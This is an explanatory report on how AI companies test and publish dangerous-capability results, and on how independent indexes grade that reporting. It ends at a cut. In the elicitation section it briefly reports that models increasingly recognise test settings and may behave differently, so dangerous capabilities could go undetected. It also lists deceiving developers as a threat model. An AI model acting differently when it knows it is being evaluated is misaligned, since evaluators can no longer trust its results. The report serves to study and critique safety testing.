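# How AI companies report their own dangerous-capability tests, and what independent assessments have found

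## How dangerous-capability tests are run and reported

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause harm on a large scale, for example help a person make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or automate AI research. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own products, usually before release. They publish some of the results in a system card, the document that describes a new model and how the company tested it. (Some companies call it a model card, and many writers call the tests "evaluations".)

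Companies test for dangerous capabilities under a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most frameworks contain thresholds, the levels of capability at which the company promises stronger protections. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. Laws in California and the European Union now cover parts of this process, but the companies still make most of the choices, and those choices affect what a published test result means.

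### From a threat to a published result

Testing starts with a threat model, a plausible route by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research were the most common in METR's comparison. Some companies add self-replication, mass persuasion, or models that deceive their developers. Each company draws up its own list. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation but OpenAI's and Meta's did not, and Meta's also left out automated AI research. A company may never test for a threat that its framework leaves out, and if it does, the framework doesn't require it to act on the results.

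The company can't test for a biological weapon by having someone build one, so it next designs a proxy, a safer task that draws on some of the same skills. In the card for GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026, OpenAI hypothesizes that a main bottleneck for novices is laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind learned by doing lab work, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot failed experiments. If that hypothesis is wrong, the scores are much weaker evidence about the threat.

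An uplift trial is a more direct proxy. It compares people who use an AI model for a relevant task with people who do the task without one. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uplift trials need recruits and time, which is presumably why question sets are so common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model released that April, lists seven biology tests of the company's own, none of which is an uplift trial.

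The company then chooses which version of the model to test. This choice affects the score because the public version refuses some questions, and a refusal scores zero even when the model could have answered. To correct for this, the company can test a helpful-only model, which it trains without refusals, or adjust the score. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% unadjusted and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as questions the model could have got right. The company's reference line for that test is 80%, so whether the model scores above it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals.

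Computing time raises a similar problem. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more computation per answer. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risk.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out the most a model can do. The number of attempts alone can change a result. In OpenAI's "cyber range", a set of simulated networks that the model tries to break into, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), against 10% with a single trial. Allowing repeated attempts makes sense because an attacker can also try again. OpenAI decides how much elicitation is enough, but it still describes its results as "a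 lower bound for potential capabilities", because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more.

Extra attempts don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

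A raw score also needs a baseline. OpenAI's biology tests variously use human experts, an earlier model and a piece of free software. Comparison with an earlier model can miss gains that build up over several models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30-point gain in biochemistry over GPT-5.4 Thinking would call for investigation, and it measured a gain of 1.35 points. Under that rule, three successive models could each gain 20 points without prompting an investigation.

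Human baselines can also change between reports. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compares virology scores with a baseline of 22.1%, which it calls the median expert's score. In the GPT-5.6 card, it gives 22.1% as the experts' mean and uses a baseline of 31%, roughly the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, a test about errors in published laboratory protocols, the baseline is 54% in both cards, but OpenAI calls it the "consensus" expert baseline in the first and the 80th-percentile expert performance in the second.

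The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework, which are mostly written in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, as METR quotes it, is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A test score can't be compared directly with that description, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are numbers on individual tests that inform its judgement. It can change these numbers. Between the two cards, after a survey of 20 independent experts, it lowered the threshold for one protein-design test from 50% to 30% and raised the threshold for a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%. Neither change affected the outcome, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, scored 7.6% on the first test and 13.7% on the second.

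A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework, for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company strengthened its protections and went ahead with the release. Companies differ in who makes the release decision. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, criticizes OpenAI because its leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and xAI because it has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a release decision.

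Finally, the company writes the system card, choosing which tests to include and how much detail to give. It can also edit the card afterwards. For example, OpenAI (2026) notes in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card that it corrected health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration.

Edits are harder to follow in the GPT-5.5 card, which exists in two versions. Both summarize a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk. In the PDF of 23 April, OpenAI reports that the new model had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, but in the web version it reports behaviour "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The update note on the web version mentions only new information about safeguards for developers' access. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a request from SecureBio, but readers can't tell.

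### TroubleshootingBench, from start to finish

TroubleshootingBench is one of the seven biology tests in the GPT-5.5 card, and one of the better described. It concerns the threat that a novice could make a known biological agent with a model's help. As a proxy for that threat, it measures the model's ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed.

To build the test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had personally used. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change at least several steps, so that the model could not recall the text from its training data. For each protocol, the scientist wrote three questions that each introduce a subtle or realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for homogenizing a sample, and describe the failed outcome. The model has to identify the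 error and correct it in a short answer. After independent expert review, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

Twelve other PhD scientists took the test to provide a baseline. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. At that score, even a strong performer on the panel answered only about 57 of the 156 questions correctly.

OpenAI shows GPT-5.5's own score in a chart but doesn't state it in the text beside the chart. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, read the chart as a rise from 36% to 50%, without specifying whether the 50% belongs to GPT-5.5 or to Pro. In the next card, OpenAI reports 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that this is lower than GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5 therefore scored above 48%, and about 50% is a reasonable reading.

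A score of 50% is decent evidence that the model can diagnose written accounts of failed experiments, from protocols it is unlikely to have seen, more often than most of a small group of PhD scientists. If each question counts once, a score of 50% on 156 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions come in threes and a model that misreads a protocol may miss all three. The expert threshold is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of twelve people is near the third-best score, and a different twelve could have moved it. The model's lead of about 14 points over the experts is probably too large for these uncertainties to explain. The gap of about two points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or some three questions, is too small to mean much.

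OpenAI suggests that that small drop is noise, or that the test has become "saturated", meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another. It would be strange for a test to saturate when models get only half marks. That might mean that many of the remaining questions have flawed or ambiguous answers, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it would happen.

The score can't show that a novice with GPT-5.5 would succeed in a laboratory, because no novice took part. The questions come from ordinary biology protocols, and each one includes a clear description of what went wrong, which a beginner may not be able to provide. The comparison with experts is also incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't state in the card how long the scientists had, whether they could search the web, or how it graded the short answers. A low score wouldn't have shown that the model was safe either, since better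 elicitation might have raised the score.

This score also probably didn't determine OpenAI's classification. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in biology and did the same with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a faster model in the same family scored below 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench and still got the "High" label. OpenAI seems to use the test as one input to a cautious overall judgement. That is defensible, but it means readers can't infer the decision from the score.

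### How voluntary publication arose

In 2019, researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was an early use of the format by a company to report dangerous capabilities. In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release and to publish reports on significant new ones, including the safety tests they had run.

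The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, though they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. By METR's count, four more companies joined later, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. System cards from that period show that alarm about dangerous capabilities is recent. In 2024, OpenAI tested how far GPT-4o helped experts and novices answer questions about creating biological threats, and rated the risk "Low".

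None of these pledges specified a common set of tests, a common baseline or a standard layout. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

### When a result is missing or bare

Without a common format, a reader who finds no result, or only a number, has to work out what happened. There are four possibilities, and people often confuse them.

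A company may not have run a given test on a model. OpenAI ran no AI self-improvement tests on GPT-5.5 Instant. It discloses this in the model's card and explains that the model is less capable than GPT-5.5, which had already fallen short of the threshold. Readers may disagree with that reasoning, but they know the tests were not run.

A company may run a dangerous-capability test and not publish the result. Outsiders can't distinguish this from not testing unless the company mentions the test. For example, the Future of Life Institute faults xAI for having no data on AI research capabilities, but the missing data alone doesn't show whether xAI skipped the tests or ran them privately.

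A company can also publish a score, or just a verdict, without the method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how much GPT-5.5 might help biology experts. OpenAI reports that the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in security-relevant capabilities over an earlier model, but it doesn't describe the tasks or give any numbers. Readers therefore can't check the verdict, though secrecy may well be justified when the subject is biological weapons.

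The last possibility is a result that an outsider can check. OpenAI's result on CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 tasks in which a model attacks web applications, comes close. OpenAI states which version it used, that it ran 34 of the 40 tasks, what the model could see, and how it scored repeated runs. An outsider could repeat most of the test, but they would have to guess which six tasks OpenAI left out, and the released model's safeguards might interfere.

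TroubleshootingBench falls somewhere in between. OpenAI describes how it built the test but keeps the questions private, because published questions would leak into the training data of later models. An outsider could verify the score only with OpenAI's cooperation. Deciding whether a company has disclosed enough of its method therefore takes judgement. The Future of Life Institute's much-quoted 2025 finding that three of seven companies reported substantive testing depends on the institute's judgement of how much is enough.

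## What the AI Safety Index found, 2025 to 2026

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in late 2024, followed by the Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. New editions come out about every six months, so the next one will probably appear around December 2026.

The figure of three out of seven companies comes from the Summer 2025 edition. The companies, their models and the graders have all changed since then, so comparing editions takes some care.

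### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute begins with a list of indicators, specific practices that its staff can look for at each company, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Dangerous-capability tests belong to Risk Assessment, which has had the same six indicators since Summer 2025: the company's own tests, how clearly it explains its elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of its tests, testing by outsiders before release, and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards).

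For each indicator, the staff gather evidence about the company and its flagship model. Most of it comes from public documents such as system cards, research papers and news reports. The rest comes from a survey of about 35 questions, which asks for information companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties with outside testers. Three of seven companies answered in Summer 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026. xAI answered both surveys in 2025 but not the latest one.

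A panel of outside experts then reads the evidence and gives letter grades. The panel had six members in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026, most of them university researchers in AI or AI governance. Panellists grade only the domains that fit their expertise. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one panellist may give the most weight to uplift trials and another to outside testers. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with plus and minus grades in between. It averages the panellists' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

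The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a score of 2.66 in the Summer 2026 index, but the company's six domain grades average 2.55. Anthropic received a B+ for Information Sharing (3.3), a B for Governance and Accountability (3.0), a B- for both Current Harms and Safety Frameworks (2.7 each), a C+ for Risk Assessment (2.3) and a D+ for Existential Safety (1.3).

The difference comes from rounding. The Future of Life Institute averages the exact domain scores, but in that edition it prints only letter grades for the domains, and it seems to round every grade down. The Summer 2025 edition gave both letters and numbers. Meta scored 1.65 for Current Harms and got a D+ (1.3), although a C- (1.7) was much nearer. Anthropic's six exact scores in the same edition average 2.64, which matches its published overall score. In Summer 2026, all nine companies have overall scores above the average of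 their letter grades, as you'd expect if the institute rounds down.

Rounding down can also make a tiny change look like a real one. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but its overall score only went from 2.31 to 2.28, which is too small a change to mean much. (The Future of Life Institute prints a C in its tables but still gives OpenAI a C+ in one line of the text.) Anthropic's score fell by a similarly insignificant 0.01, and its grade stayed the same.

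The overall grade is also a poor guide to how well a company reports dangerous-capability tests, because Risk Assessment makes up only a sixth of it. In Summer 2026, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- overall and an F in Risk Assessment. xAI got an F overall but a D- in Risk Assessment, and it published more about dangerous capabilities than either of them. It ranked lower overall partly because panellists failed it on Current Harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Those reports are a good reason for a low safety grade, but they are unrelated to dangerous-capability tests such as those for biological weapons.

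### Risk Assessment in three editions

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Its assessment covered evidence up to 24 June 2025.

"Substantive" is a judgement, but the appendix to that edition shows roughly what qualified. Staff described how much detail each company gave, from minimal to high. Anthropic reported more than ten biology and chemistry tests for Claude Opus 4, with human and other models' scores as baselines. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave a moderate level of detail on biology for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively. All three companies also published numbers for cyberattack tests.

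Meta was not among the three of seven companies that reported results. In the card for Llama 4 Maverick, it reported having tested the model for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but it gave no numbers and almost no details. The staff found nothing on these risks for xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek's R1 or GLM-4 from Zhipu AI, the company now called Z.ai.

The finding is therefore about what companies published, and it doesn't establish that the testing was good, even at the three companies that passed. The panellist who gave Anthropic the highest score of any company still had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time".

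The count was also soon out of date. The panel finished grading in early July 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 shortly afterwards. For the Winter 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute added Alibaba Cloud, bringing the index to eight companies. That edition's closest equivalent to the earlier finding is that more companies had tested for the risks of advanced AI. xAI and Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risk, "joining" the original three.

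I'd be wary of turning this into "five of eight", because the institute didn't give that figure and sharing more about a process is a lower bar than reporting substantive tests. In the same edition, the institute put xAI and Z.ai in a lower tier with Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and found that companies across the whole tier still had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures. It advised DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to start with system cards and basic tests.

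The Summer 2026 edition added a ninth company, Mistral, which is European. The Future of Life Institute again described tiers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the lead, Meta a step behind, and the other five offering "little of substance to assess". The Risk Assessment grades from all three editions follow, with the exact scores the institute printed for Summer 2025.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
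|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.5) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.2) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.8) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D (1.0) | D | D+ |
| xAI | F (0) | D | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F (0.35) | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

Between the two editions of 2025, six of the seven companies went up and Meta stayed level. In Summer 2026, six of eight went down, Google DeepMind stayed level and Meta went up. Some of the movement must come from the companies, since most had new flagship models with new documents. But I suspect a good part of it comes from the graders, because it would be strange if nearly the whole industry had improved its testing in under five months and then let it slip in the next seven. Two panellists joined for Winter 2025, and for Summer 2026 two others left and one joined.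 Panellists may also expect more from companies as the models become more capable.

The Future of Life Institute assessed the same DeepSeek model, R1, in both 2025 editions of the index, yet DeepSeek's grade rose from zero to a D, a gain of at least a full point. DeepSeek may have published something new about R1 in between, or panellists may have read the evidence more generously because they received more systematic briefings on Chinese regulation for the Winter 2025 edition.

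Meta's grade has the opposite problem, because it rose only one step, from D to D+, between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Over that year, Meta went from a bare claim about Llama 4 to a long report on its Muse Spark model, with test results and conclusions about risk. I can't find a bigger improvement in the index's evidence on biology and cyberattack over the same period.

So a change in a company's grade from one edition to the next is weak evidence that its reporting has changed. The order within an edition seems more reliable, since the same three companies ranked highest each time under three somewhat different panels. But the grades don't show how far apart those companies are. In Summer 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment for its broader set of tests and its range of outside testers, but all three leaders have a C+ and the edition gives no exact domain scores,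 so readers can't tell how large OpenAI's lead is.

### What nine companies reported on biology and cyberattack

The evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades. In the appendix to the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute lists what each company published about its flagship model: the tests, some of the method, and any decision the company made under its safety framework. The table below sorts those entries by whether a company published results with a conclusion about risk, scores without one, or nothing. This tally isn't a headline finding of the index.

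| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Results and decision: strong protections needed, but below the threshold for novel weapons | Results and an overall assessment, but no decision under its framework |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Results and decision: "High", below "Critical" | Results and decision: "High", below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results and decision: below the threshold | Results and decision: past the early-warning level, below the threshold |
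| Meta, Muse Spark | Results and decision: high risk without protections, moderate or lower with them | Results and decision: moderate risk |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores only | Scores only |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Nothing | One score, not presented as risk assessment |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Four of the nine companies published results together with a conclusion about risk, compared with three of seven in the Summer 2025 edition. The share barely changed (44% against 43%), but that is misleading because Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, neither of which published such results, weren't in the earlier edition. Among the original seven, the number rose from three to four because Meta now does this too. The comparison seems fair, since sorting the Summer 2025 entries in the same way gives the same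 three companies that the institute counted.

Anthropic's cyber entry fits least well. The company reported many results, including that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the tasks on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, when scored on single attempts. Overall, it judged the model "roughly similar" to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in cyber capabilities. But the institute's staff marked framework decisions as "not applicable" for cyber, and in 2025 they had noted that Anthropic's framework set no formal threshold for it. If the count includes only companies that made a decision under their own framework, the cyber total falls to three.

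The companies in the table also differ in whether they decided that a model had passed its threshold. Anthropic had eleven experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known biological and chemical weapons. They found it good at pulling together published research but weak where a task needed a new approach. Anthropic concluded that it's hard to be confident whether the model passes its threshold for known weapons, and that the model needs strong protections anyway. Meta similarly could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to one of Meta's threat scenarios if released without protections. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro falls short of its threshold because the model gives accurate and actionable information but not complete enough instructions for the critical stages.

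Each company applied its own threshold and decided for itself how much doubt should trigger protections, so readers can't tell from the labels alone whether Muse Spark is more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for much of the detail, and the institute's staff used both documents for the company's entries. Panellists found Google DeepMind's reporting slightly less detailed than that of the other two leaders.

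xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 on several sets of biology and chemistry questions, including ones on failed experiments, and on two cyber tests. It compared the scores with those of other models, and in some cases with those of humans, but didn't assign the model a risk level. This is odd, because the Future of Life Institute had noted in Winter 2025 that xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds. A company with numerical thresholds and numerical scores could presumably just compare them.

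Z.ai's entries are harder to classify. For biology, the appendix records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety tests. This implies that there were tests, but the company gave no details of them. For cyberattack, Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The score appeared in a technical report on what the model can do, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it had nothing to do with risk assessment. Readers worried about cyberattack can still learn something from the score, but Z.ai drew no conclusion about danger.

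The gaps matter more for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which release the full weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can download and modify the models. According to the institute, none of the three builds in safeguards that resist tampering. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, the company couldn't take it back. The one advantage is that outsiders can test the models without asking permission, but only after release.

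The table covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, and companies have released newer models since. OpenAI's later cards, for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, leave it in the same category, although it raised its cyber decision to "Critical" for Astra. The other companies' rows reflect only the evidence up to 3 June. xAI's row could change most easily, because one card that states a risk level would move it up.

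Some rows may have been out of date even in June. The institute judged xAI's risk testing on Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November 2025, but used Grok 4.3 for several of its safety benchmarks. The rows for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have similar mismatches. Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 trailed another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, on both of its tests of biological sequence design. The institute focuses on publicly released models because companies disclose too little about internal use for it to grade, so the index can miss a company's most capable system.

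### Objections to the index

The most basic problem is that the Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It also says that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The survey and investigative journalism it uses help fill gaps, but the survey answers are also claims by the companies.

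This objection applies more to the grades than to the counts. "Three of seven" and the table above describe what companies published, and anyone can check them against the system cards. A grade is supposed to reflect how well a company assesses risk, but a company that ran excellent tests in secret would still get an F, and one that wrote up weak tests at length could get a higher grade.

The scale that panellists use for Risk Assessment also makes the grades harder to interpret. For an A, a company needs state-of-the-art tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential". The institute's staff found no independent review of safety tests at any of the nine companies, so none could earn an A. Taken literally, the condition about harm also means that a company would get a lower grade if it tested its model thoroughly, found a dangerous capability and reported it honestly. Panellists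 may well ignore that condition, but readers can't tell from the grade how they interpreted it.

Panellists have a lot of freedom, and only a few may have set each grade. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI a score of 0.35 for Risk Assessment. Every grade on the scale is a multiple of 0.1, so one, three or five panellists can't average 0.35, but two can if one gives an F (0) and the other a D- (0.7). Two panellists could also have produced the other six Risk Assessment scores in that edition, though so could four or six. For Winter 2025, the Institute required at least three panellists per domain. Even with three, if one panellist changes a grade by a full letter, the average shifts by 0.33, which is usually enough to change the printed letter.

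The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes grades less consistent. Choosing their own weights also lets panellists emphasise whatever seems most important for a particular company, which a fixed formula can't do. The trade-off is reasonable, but it would be easier to defend if the institute published the individual grades. It keeps them confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every panellist gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

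The institute also isn't neutral, because it campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Since Winter 2025, one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain has been whether a company endorsed that statement, which is awkward because it rewards companies for supporting the grader's own campaign. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

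The effect on the scores is probably small. If a panellist weighted the ten indicators equally, the statement would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points, and it doesn't count towards the Risk Assessment score. In its defence, the institute points out that outside experts assign the grades, that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it publishes the evidence they saw. Publishing the evidence is the best defence, because readers who distrust the grades can judge the evidence themselves. But the institute's staff choose the indicators and decide what evidence to include, and at least one panellist, Sneha Revanur, leads an organization that campaigns for AI regulation.

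The last objection is that the index treats Chinese companies unfairly. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower their scores, because it rewards self-regulation and publishing information, which are both less common in China. A generative AI service offered to the Chinese public must also pass a security assessment under government supervision, and regulators may run their own tests. A company could therefore have given its regulator information that it didn't publish.

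The institute responded by including a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in the evidence for each domain, starting with the next edition in Winter 2025. The summaries cover national laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. Panellists need this context because the categories can mislead Western readers. A "voluntary" standard, for example, can be close to compulsory when regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding rule. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel for the same edition. The Future of Life Institute reports that panellists praised Chinese companies for some practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

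However, the summary weakens the objection for dangerous-capability tests. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or defines how to assess them. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications but doesn't specify which risks to assess, and its rule doesn't cover models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as those companies are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but requires tests only for cyberattack. An early draft of China's main national standard on generative AI security mentioned frontier risks, but by mid-2025 the current draft did not.

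So Chinese regulation may explain why these companies publish little in general, but it gives no particular reason to think that regulators are receiving results from biological weapons tests that the public can't see. The three companies may still run such tests on their own initiative. Mistral, a French company, published just as little. The "nothing" entries for Chinese companies probably describe their public reporting accurately, but the Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that language barriers might affect how it assessed non-English sources, so it could have missed a document published only in Chinese.

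## Other assessments and why their counts differ

Five months after the Future of Life Institute counted three of seven companies, a team of university researchers published a count of four of thirteen. Their four included IBM and AI21 Labs, which the institute's index doesn't cover, but not Google, which the institute had counted. Around the same time, one group scored the promises in companies' safety frameworks, and another used language models to grade companies' documentation and ranked xAI near the top.

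These results conflict less than they seem to, because each assessment asked a different question.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The count of four out of thirteen comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that can be used to build many products. The index measures how much companies disclose about these models, on subjects from training data to water use.

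The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Only five indicators are under the heading of risks.

Each indicator is worth one point, with no half marks. Two team members score every answer independently, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies then see their draft scores and can correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

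The scoring can be strict, as Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows. Google described several kinds of training data but got no point on how it acquires data, partly because it wrote "for example", which left unclear whether its list was complete. It got a point on synthetic data because it named the model families that generated the data. Some points are easier to get. A company can get the point on the pay and protections of people who label data by disclosing that it doesn't know. A company can therefore get a point for answering a specific question even if the answer is worrying.

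Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and IBM, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. The team compiled reports from public sources for the other six, which include Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could use the report to publish information for the first time. They also seem somewhat more open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company has released the model's weights, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

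### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (40 in the abstract). Wan and colleagues write that the earlier progress on transparency "has deteriorated". But about two thirds of the fall comes from a change in which companies they scored.

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, which accounts for five or six points of the overall drop. The other 11 or 12 points come from changes in which companies were included. The five that left after 2024 had above-average scores, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

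Even the drop among the nine companies is hard to interpret, because the team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. It adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 from scratch, and several are deliberately harder to meet. For example, a company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points.

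Differences in the models assessed also affect the comparison. Mistral's score fell 37 points, the most of any company, but its 2024 answers covered a model with open weights, while the 2025 edition assessed a closed one, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Overall, 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

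Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trains on. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the fall in the average score from 58 to 40. But they don't concern dangerous-capability tests, so the lower average is not evidence that companies now report less about those tests.

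### What "four of thirteen" counts

A company gets the point for the relevant indicator, "Risks evaluation", if it evaluates "the model's risks prior to its release" and discloses them "concurrent with release". AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got it. Only IBM got the point for reproducibility, which requires a company to have disclosed "code and prompts to allow for an external reproduction" of its risk evaluation.

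By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results on release, under an indicator with almost the same wording. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Nine companies disclosed which risks they had considered, so at least five of them named risks without meeting the standard for reporting results.

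The indicator doesn't specify which risks a company has to evaluate, and this matters a lot for IBM. As Wan and colleagues quote it, IBM's answer consists of seven scores from a test framework called ATTAQ. They cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. These scores might tell a business whether a chatbot will embarrass it. They don't show whether the model could help someone to make a biological weapon or break into a network. (They also belong to Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship.)

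IBM may not need to run the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a model that cheap is much less likely to have dangerous capabilities than a leading one. IBM's score of 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, should not be read as a score for reporting dangerous-capability tests. The index team discloses that Stanford's center has industry partnerships with IBM and Google, and says these did not affect the results. The team publishes its reason for each point, so readers can check the scoring.

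The reproducibility indicator is also poorly suited to dangerous-capability tests. Publishing the full code and prompts of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon and spoil the test for later models, so companies have good reasons to fail the indicator on such tests. None of the 13 companies discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, which is harder to excuse. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

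### Scoring promises

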